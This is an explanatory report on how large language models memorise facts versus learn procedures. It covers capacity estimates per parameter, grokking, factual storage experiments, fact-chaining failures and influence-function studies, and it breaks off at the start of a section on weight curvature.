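# Memorisation and process learning in large language models, and whether memorised knowledge can trap training

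## Memorising an answer and learning how to work it out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks it for the capital of France or the sum of 47 and 38, it may reproduce something from its training text or carry out a procedure that yields the answer, and the reply looks the same either way. Here, memorisation means storing information about particular training examples that does not follow from any general rule the model has learned. Process learning means learning a procedure that gives correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Its observable sign is generalisation, which is correct performance on such inputs.

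### How training works

Text enters a model as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be words, fragments of words or numbers. A model may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for example, as D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). In Llama3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*). The model therefore receives 47 as one symbol, and nothing in that symbol shows that the number consists of a 4 and a 7.

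A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns the tokens it has received into a prediction. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family whose makers published the weights, data and code, has 379 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. Gradient descent reduces this loss in small steps. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next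 batch of text.

Three kinds of training matter here. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. In it, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The order of the later stages varies. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3*, while the K2-Horizon team trained its largest model by reinforcement learning and finished with a round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to match a given text token by token, but in reinforcement learning with a checker of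 final answers, it has no text to match and any route to a correct result earns the same reward.

### One set of sums, two solutions

There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, from 10 + 10 to 99 + 99. Suppose we train a network on a random half of them, counting the loss only on the answer, until it completes all 4,050 correctly.

One way to succeed is to use a lookup table with 4,050 entries, which returns 85 for 47 + 38. Another is the procedure that children learn, which adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. This procedure also requires some memorisation, but the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying cover every case. Both solutions can give the right answers probabilities close enough to one to bring the training loss as close to zero as desired. Testing them on the other 4,050 sums would distinguish them, because the procedure gets those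 sums right and the table has no entries for them.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a pure table as a control, for addition modulo 113 (addition in which only the remainder after division by 113 counts). The table stores 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and returns a blank for the rest, so on unseen pairs it can only guess among 113 answers, which gives about 0.9% correct. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If the table of two-digit sums acquired a single rule, that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, it would get about half of the missing sums right, because the training set included the same pair in reverse order for about half of them. A model can therefore score 50% on unseen sums without having learned anything about how to add.

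Real networks sometimes memorise the answers and sometimes learn how to work them out. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network that underlies nearly all language models) on part of the table of an arithmetical operation and tested them on the rest. Every number was an abstract symbol, as 47 is in Llama3-8B, so the networks had to infer from the equations alone how the symbols were related. For division modulo 97, a network eventually completed the unseen half of the table, long after it had fitted the seen half, a delay known as grokking. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, a network fitted the equations it was trained on but in effect learned only a table of answers, failing to generalise within the time allowed even when trained on 95% of the table.

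Some solutions fall between a table of memorised answers and the full procedure. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early attempt to train a network to predict the output of short computer programs, lists some candidates for addition. The network could add digit by digit and ignore the carry, which is right whenever there is nothing to carry, or it could memorise all the two-digit sums and break longer additions into two-digit pieces. Either would score reasonably well. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show how far the network relied on memorisation, because training and test problems came from the same distribution.

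### What a low training loss leaves open

A network can fit a large set of real photographs even when their labels follow no pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and made a copy with randomly drawn labels. They then trained the same networks on both versions with the same settings. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs in both cases. On new photographs, it scored between 86% and 89% after training on the true labels, depending on the other techniques in use, and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images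 in a thousand categories, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning.

The labels in the random copy followed no pattern, so the network must have stored them. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence of how the network achieved it. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, but their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share that was random. One network can evidently learn the pattern that remains and also store the exceptions, so memorisation and process learning can coexist in a single set of weights.

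But the experiment is limited because random labels leave no rule to learn. A network that memorises them may still learn a rule, rather than memorise, when there is one. With the true labels the networks did generalise, although they could have memorised those too. The reason is disputed. The popular answer is that training favours the simplest of the models that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects the relevant kind of simplicity with success on new cases. If they are right, whether networks learn rules rather than memorise has to be established case by case.

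Data that fit more than one solution are underdetermined, and the word has a second use that needs keeping apart from this one.

In training, underdetermination means that the data fit both recall and a procedure, or several different procedures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. Their version of the problem is worse than the one in the sums example because the usual test on held-out data does not detect it. One network might add two-digit numbers by a method that fails at three digits, while another uses a method that works at any length. Both would get all 8,100 two-digit sums right. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in image recognition, medical prediction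 and language processing. Models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run their training scored alike on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests designed to probe a particular behaviour.

Underdetermination at answer time means that the problem given to a trained model does not fix a single answer or a single method. For example, "When did the president take office?" has no single answer until someone names the country, while "What is 47 + 38?" has one answer but can be worked out in several ways. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back when they should. When a question lacks necessary information, it counts asking for clarification or setting out several readings as a success, and giving one answer without comment as a failure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 27 of 471 attempted answers to such questions stated an assumption or noted that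 something was missing, and 52% of the attempted answers were wrong. Guessing does often work, though. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested requirements that a prompt had left out, and found that in 41.1% of cases models met them more than 98% of the time anyway. Since the prompt does not supply what is missing, much of what fills the gap must come from training. This connects the two senses of underdetermination, because when training has not determined which solution a model learns, a question that is also underdetermined shows which one it learned.

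### From verbatim text to full procedures

A lookup table and a carrying procedure are the two ends of a range, with verbatim text at the memorising end. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for verbatim memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues word for word. They distinguish this from factual memorisation, in which the model retains the content but not the wording, and can answer a question about something it has seen only in a document. They say the model can generalise such a fact to new settings, which is true in the sense that it can use the fact in sentences it has never seen. The fact still counts as memorised on the definition above, because no general rule would have produced it.

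Someone who knows that the capital of France is Paris and the capital of Japan is Tokyo cannot deduce the capital of Australia. The closest thing to a rule is to choose the largest city, which gives Sydney, but the capital is Canberra. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls facts arbitrary when the training data doesn't help a model infer the ones that are missing from it, and contrasts them with systematic facts, which follow from others. Birthdays are the clearest example of arbitrary facts, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and no pattern to narrow them down. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Better reasoning won't recover a birthday the model never stored, unless the model can look it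 up or derive it from the prompt.

Sums are systematic, so a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the equation before, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* But it can also store sums. The 4,050 answers in the example amount to at most about 30,000 bits. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the answers would fit into fewer than ten thousand parameters. Lack of capacity therefore won't make even a very small network switch from storing the table to learning the procedure.

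Rules of thumb that work on some inputs fall between facts and procedures. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of four language models that produce the answers to short arithmetic problems, and found large numbers of units that each respond to a simple pattern. One unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it is active together with many others, and their small contributions combine to favour 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and had to give the result without writing out any working, so the finding does not apply to models that calculate step by step.

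This kind of step-by-step working is the clearest example of a full procedure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the name, checked each letter, and correctly answered 1. The same method would work for a word that had never appeared in any text.

### Minima, and the question they raise

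Researchers usually use the picture of a landscape to discuss whether a model can move along this range once training has put it somewhere. If a model had only two parameters, every setting of them would be a point on a map, and the height of the ground at that point would be the training loss. Real models have billions of parameters, but the same terms apply. Gradient descent moves the model downhill. A local minimum is the bottom of a hollow, where every small step leads uphill even though there is lower ground elsewhere. A global minimum is a point with no lower point anywhere on the map.

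For the two-digit sums, the lookup table and the carrying procedure both have a training loss of zero. Since the loss cannot be negative, both are global minima, so it is not quite right to say, as people who worry about memorisation often do, that the model is stuck in a local minimum. The two differ only in their loss on sums outside the training set, which gradient descent does not use. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) showed that ordinary training of image networks can reach global minima that generalise poorly. In this report, a bad minimum is a setting of the weights that fits the training data but generalises poorly, and that further training does not leave. The last condition matters most, and "trapped" has several senses that we will need to distinguish when we discuss later evidence.

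Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that most text on the internet gives results without the reasoning behind them, so a language model can lower its loss by exploiting which tokens tend to occur together. From lines like 5 + 3 = 8, it may learn which symbol usually follows a plus sign and a digit without learning to add. Reinforcement learning then starts from this model and mainly explores the kinds of answer the model already tends to give. They hypothesise that pretraining may leave models in a "local minimum" of reasoning that they cannot easily escape during later reinforcement learning.

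Memorisation would stop later training from finding a better procedure only if the memorised solution survived further training, including training on examples that it gets wrong. Memorisation would also have to be the reason the model doesn't find the procedure, since a network may also fail to find one because it is too small, has seen too few examples, or stopped training too soon.

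## How much factual knowledge the weights can hold

A few thousand parameters can store a table of two-digit sums, but no language model has enough parameters to store all the text it is trained on. A model's capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can store about its training data. (One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.) Published estimates range from less than one bit per parameter to about four, partly because researchers have counted different things.

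### Storing random text

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random text, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They drew each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 and arranged the tokens in sequences of 64. Each token carries 11 bits of information, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and a thousand sequences contain 704,000.

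They trained small transformers on these sequences for a million steps and calculated how far each model could compress its own training data. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token that the model gives probability *p*. A model that has stored nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so encoding a sequence takes 704 bits. That number falls almost to zero if the model has stored the sequence, because it then gives each correct token a probability close to one. The total number of bits saved across the dataset is the amount of information the model holds. This total grows with the number of sequences until the weights are full, then levels off at the model's capacity.

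With ordinary text, part of the saving comes from grammar, arithmetic and other general knowledge. Morris and colleagues leave that part out by defining unintended memorisation as

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

where X is the training data, Θ is the process that generated the data, Θ̂ is the trained model, and H is the number of bits needed to describe the data given whatever stands after the bar. In words, it is the number of bits that someone who already had the general rules would need to write the data down, minus the number they would need if they had the trained model as well. Suppose the training data include the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. Anyone who can multiply could write those digits down without further information, so the first term is close to zero, and the model has memorised almost nothing on this measure even if it recites the number perfectly.

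For random strings, the only rule is that all tokens are equally likely, so the first term is the full 11 bits per token. The true Θ for ordinary text is unknown, so the researchers substitute another language model, either a larger one or one trained on far more data. The result depends somewhat on that choice.

On random strings, the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the precision of every weight increased capacity by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. They also come from models of up to about 20 million parameters, so applying them to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400.

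### When the text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from the web, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorisation first rose with the size of the dataset, as it had for random strings. It then fell as the models replaced details of particular passages with patterns that held across many.

As the training set grew, the loss on new text fell, rose as the data approached the model's capacity, and dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. This pattern is called double descent. One theory the researchers mention is that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, which produces generalisation. They call the change "grokking", but they are comparing datasets of different sizes, whereas the word usually describes a delay within a single training run.

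The theory is plausible for ordinary text, but the curve alone doesn't establish it, because Morris and colleagues found the same rise and fall with random strings, which share no pattern. A model that has memorised random strings predicts new ones confidently and is nearly always wrong. Once it is trained on more strings than it can store, its predictions probably become less confident, which would lower the loss on new strings without any generalisation.

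### Storing facts

Training on random strings measures how much a model can store, but not how much of that could be knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual storage by inventing up to 20 million people. Each has a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer, all chosen at random, and a short biography assembled from stock sentences. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and two pronouns. The base-2 logarithm of their product gives 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many of these bits a model had learned by adding up its loss on the names and values alone, leaving out stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance".

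Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching 2 bits required about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording. With 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass over the web may provide a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only one to the birthday of a little-known poet.

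When seven of every eight training tokens came from useless text, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages, much as a web address might identify an encyclopaedia, reduced the factor of 20 to 2. Rounding trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely affected how much knowledge they stored, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

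Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. They used a table of real companies and trained models of up to half a billion parameters to give, say, a company's founding date or legal representative. Capacity was the largest number of facts for which a model still answered at least 95% correctly. It grew in proportion to the number of parameters, leaving out the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. A line fitted to small models correctly predicted the capacity of one eight times larger. Longer training helped less and less, following

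C = C\* − α · exp(−β · epochs)

where C is the capacity after a given number of epochs (passes over the data), C\* is the limit it approaches, and α and β are fitted constants. Capacity levelled off at around 1,000 epochs, and with fewer than about 35 the models could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately.

Lu and colleagues estimate that storing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 training passes over the facts. They conclude that models should look up many facts instead of memorising them. Some designs include a lookup memory outside the main network.

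### Why the estimates differ

Morris and colleagues count every token of a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and values, though their models also use capacity for wording and for connecting each value with the right person. The experiments also differ in the amount of training. A model of 6.9 million parameters would have seen each random string more than 50,000 times if the dataset were just large enough to fill it, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies.

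Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, obtained a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained small transformers on equation-like strings with random answers and counted only the answers. They needed the figure mainly to study how quickly models memorise, which depends on how much of a model's capacity the dataset takes up.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size. They generated random three-part facts, in the form (Paris, capital of, France), and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them. Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. They tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The width needed for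 *N* facts grew only with the logarithm of *N*, and a network of width 19 could store 49,920 facts with 4,617 parameters in its main body.

This seems far better than 2 bits per parameter because the 4,617 leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each person or place in these experiments was its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and contained 99% of all the parameters for the largest dataset. When Basareh and colleagues included the table, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

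Another of their experiments suggests that the table held much of the information. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 144, which shrank the table, and the necessary width rose from 6 to 46. Counting every parameter, the network stored roughly 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 144, so the capacity per parameter was similar wherever the network stored the facts.

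| Source | What the model stored | What counts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | Every token | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Names and values | About 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | The last part of each fact | 2.04–2.19 for the larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to equations | The answers | 0.785 |

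Basareh et al. and Song and Ye counted only what the model had to produce, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly three. Differences in training probably explain much of that gap, since Song and Ye used one fixed procedure. For facts in a well-trained model, 2 bits per parameter is the best-supported figure.

Theorists have proved that, in principle, about √*N* parameters can memorise *N* facts. But each parameter would have to store more information as *N* grew, which is impossible at fixed precision. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that step-by-step reasoning does not remove this limit, since some sets of *N* items require a number of parameters roughly proportional to *N* with or without it.

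### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 2 gigabytes. They estimate the training text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much as 3.6 gigabytes.

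Even this comparison understates the gap, because the seven-terabyte figure makes sense only for compressed text. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, it is less than half a byte per token, while a token of English averages about four characters. Uncompressed, the text would be about 60 terabytes. On average, the model can store about one five-hundredth of a bit per training token.

The weights can therefore hold a verbatim copy of at most a tiny fraction of the training text, but that could still be a great deal of text. If each token took half a byte, 3.6 gigabytes would hold more than 50,000 books of 100,000 words, provided the model stored nothing else. The average is also a poor guide to any particular passage, because models memorise some passages more than others. Morris and colleagues trained a model of 20 million parameters on more web text than it could hold and found that it memorised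 passages with rare words most. Of the 20 passages it had memorised best, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

They also tested verbatim recall by prompting models with the first half of each 64-token training passage. With very small training sets, the models completed every passage. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes therefore came from text that was easy to predict, so a verbatim continuation doesn't by itself prove memorisation. But the researchers had removed all duplicates, and real training data repeat licences, prayers and famous speeches many times, so this result doesn't show that models have stopped reciting those.

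A model can also retain something of a passage without being able to recite it. In some of these experiments, Morris and colleagues could use the model's loss to tell training passages from new ones very reliably (a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5), although the model completed none of the training passages.

### Why rare facts reward memorisation

Even with so little room per token, a model can reduce its errors on new data by storing things it has seen only once. Vitaly Feldman explained why in his long-tail argument, published in 2020. As Morris and colleagues summarise his definition, a model has memorised an example to the extent that adding the example to the training set changes the model's prediction for it.

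Suppose a collection of bird photographs includes thousands of sparrows and a single kakapo, a rare flightless parrot. One picture isn't enough for a learning program to determine whether the label is a mistake or kakapos are a real kind of bird that will appear again. Storing the picture with its label does little harm if the label is wrong, because few future photographs will look like it, and lets the program recognise the next kakapo if the label is right. A program that keeps only patterns supported by many examples will misidentify that kakapo and other rare birds like it.

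Each rare kind of example matters very little, but in many natural collections the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the data. A program that does not memorise them makes more errors on new examples. The increase in its error rate is roughly the number of training examples that are the only one of their kind, multiplied by the expected share of future data from each such kind.

The argument applies most strongly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but it is no reason to memorise sums. Successful training should therefore produce some memorisation.

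### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If facts take up room, the number of obscure facts a model can recall should roughly indicate its size. Li (2026) uses this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of models.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. They ask, for example, when a little-known museum was founded, or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li assigned the tiers by testing six models of increasing size, so that a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers. In the revised version, which uses 1,311 of the questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 openly available models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

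accuracy = *a* · log₁₀(parameters) + *b*

Every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. The fitted line accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below each estimate. Li estimates that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

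The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC reran Li's code and found two problems. That version deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. This favoured small models, which guess more, and so the line Li used to convert accuracy into model size rose more steeply. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, to be ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

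Sturb and LawrenceC take the swing as evidence that the method is unreliable, and do not regard 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and wrote that "no single point estimate is honest". The revision removes the deductions, drops 89 questions and gives a range for every model. These changes help, but a good fit to open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a small deduction that fitted the open models even better, with an R² of 0.925, but they thought its estimates for closed models were too low.

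The largest estimates also warrant caution because they are extrapolations from a line with only two sizes of open model at its top, about 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters. Refusals also lower a model's score, and with it the estimated size. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at only 236 billion parameters, far below its predecessors, but the later Opus models decline to answer much more often. Li treats such figures as lower bounds.

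The method gives better evidence about how storage works than about the size of any one model. Between 2023 and mid-2026, newer open models did no better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This result held up in all the tests Sturb and LawrenceC applied to the first version. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies more on reasoning, models of a given size improved by about two percentage points a month. Better training has evidently reduced the number of parameters needed for reasoning, but not the number needed to store facts.

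How often a fact appears in the training text also matters more than how famous its subject is. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time, whereas for obscure ones the two rates differed by only four points. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but rarely mentions the year it opened.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot use

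All these capacity estimates are based on what a model can reproduce in a familiar form. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models given one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, stored nearly as many bits as models that saw each person described in many wordings. But their earlier work showed that a model can memorise such fixed biographies word for word and still be almost completely unable to answer questions about them, while a model trained on varied wordings could answer. Two models can therefore store about the same number of bits even though only one can use what it stored to answer questions.

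A model trained on sentences that name a company and then its legal representative may also fail to name the company when given the representative. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The training objective helps explain it, because next-token training on those sentences raises the probability of the person's name after the company's name but does not reward predicting the company's name from the person's.

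Lu and colleagues tested whether models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately. They trained one model on both versions of the same facts, and another on forward facts about one set of companies and reverse facts about a different set. If a model stored each fact once and used it in both directions, the first task should have been much easier. The two models memorised about the same share of their facts, which suggests that each direction took up separate capacity. Lu and colleagues got a similar result for facts that follow from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes.

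Basareh and colleagues obtained different results after more careful tuning. Their networks needed less width for symmetric relations, in which A is related to B exactly as B is to A, and for facts derivable in two steps. This reduction disappeared when the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as much earlier work had. Separate storage may therefore result partly from how researchers train transformers. But these networks were trained on both directions, so the result doesn't show that a network can answer in a direction it wasn't trained on.

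In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, written as questions and answers. The models mostly did not know these facts beforehand. One fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. After training, the models recalled between 97% and 100% of the individual facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two together. The models did much better, 77% to 98%, when they had to find what two facts had in common, probably because the answer was usually one they had already learned to give.

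Dai and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was missing or merely in the wrong place. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The researchers copied the model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer into another layer of the same model, then let the computation continue. This added no new information, yet accuracy on the chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. They infer that fine-tuning often stores a fact in layers that support direct recall, where the layers that combine facts cannot use it.

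They chose which layer to copy after seeing which worked best, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method could recover. Even then, about half the chained questions or more remained wrong, so misplaced knowledge can explain only part of the failure. They also used the idea in training, pushing a middle layer to represent the subject as a deeper layer does. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in one family of models without harming recall.

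Their account of why ordinary fine-tuning stops short describes one way memorisation can trap training. As fine-tuning continued, usable versions of a fact sometimes spread to the layers where they were needed, and the model began to answer the chained question. In other cases the spread stopped. Once a model recites the training answers correctly, its loss is close to zero and gradient descent has almost nothing left to correct, so the fact stays where it is. This traps only training that keeps using the same questions, and different training can evidently make use of facts learned by rote. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes experiments in which models first memorised facts by rote and then learned to generalise over them, with far fewer examples than standard fine-tuning requires.

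## How recall and reasoning differ inside a trained model

Where a model stores a fact seems to affect whether the model can reason with it. Researchers have asked more generally whether recall and reasoning use different parts of a model. They have compared the two by examining the training documents that influence an answer, the model's weights, and its activations, which are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

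### Tracing answers to training documents

To find out how much a document contributed to an answer, one could remove it from the training data, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining:

influence of *x* = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*x*)

Here L(*x*) is the model's loss on document *x*, and f is the log-probability the model gives to the answer. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the training loss, which is how quickly its slope changes in each direction. A document scores highly if weight changes that make the document easier to predict would also make the answer more likely.

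H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute for a language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced an approximation that made the method practical for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data. They sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) from that data and scored each one against 80 questions per model. Forty questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and forty required step-by-step mathematics of a kind the model could do reliably. The smaller model evaluated expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope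 of a line through two points. To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each score by the amount of information in the answer.

For mathematical questions of the same type, a document's influence on one question usually predicted its influence on the others. For example, a document that helped a model calculate one slope tended to help it calculate slopes from different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues also mostly found no correlation among control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so shared wording doesn't explain the difference. Some of the correlation among the mathematical questions seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

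They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%. These contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A further search found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so a lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain the arithmetic result. The evidence is much weaker for slopes and equations, where the same search found only three such steps.

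The 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. One example was a short JavaScript function that divides *y*₂ − *y*₁ by *x*₂ − *x*₁. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the rankings for reasoning questions as in the sample overall. StackExchange documents were also over-represented among those that made the answers less likely, so more code doesn't necessarily help.

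Single documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on mathematical ones, and their influence varied more between factual questions. This suggests that recalling a fact depends more on particular documents being in the training data than mathematical reasoning does. However, in the larger model, the top documents held a smaller share of the total influence for factual questions than for mathematical ones, so each fact doesn't necessarily come from a handful of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence across many documents, though they say the result may be noise.

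The main limitation is that the researchers scored only a sample of the pretraining documents. Documents outside the sample might contain the exact problems the models solved, so the models could be recalling rare text that was never scored. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple calculations, particularly because the documents they did find were so relevant. They also scored only pretraining documents, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

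The estimates are rough. Ruis and colleagues used only the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and left out those of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In a test of estimation accuracy in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), this shortcut scored 0.523, against 0.612 with all the weights. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that a document may score highly because of a feature that tends to accompany the one of interest. A page about slopes, for example, might score highly because it is full of coordinates and equals signs. The control questions make this explanation less likely for the correlations, but they can't rule it out for individual documents.

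### Removing the flattest directions in the weights

The curvature in H can also help to locate memorised text. A direction in weight space is sharp if a small step along it raises the loss steeply, and flat if the step barely changes the loss. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharp in some directions. A model's recall of a memorised passage depends on precise values of certain weights, and a small change to them can disrupt it.

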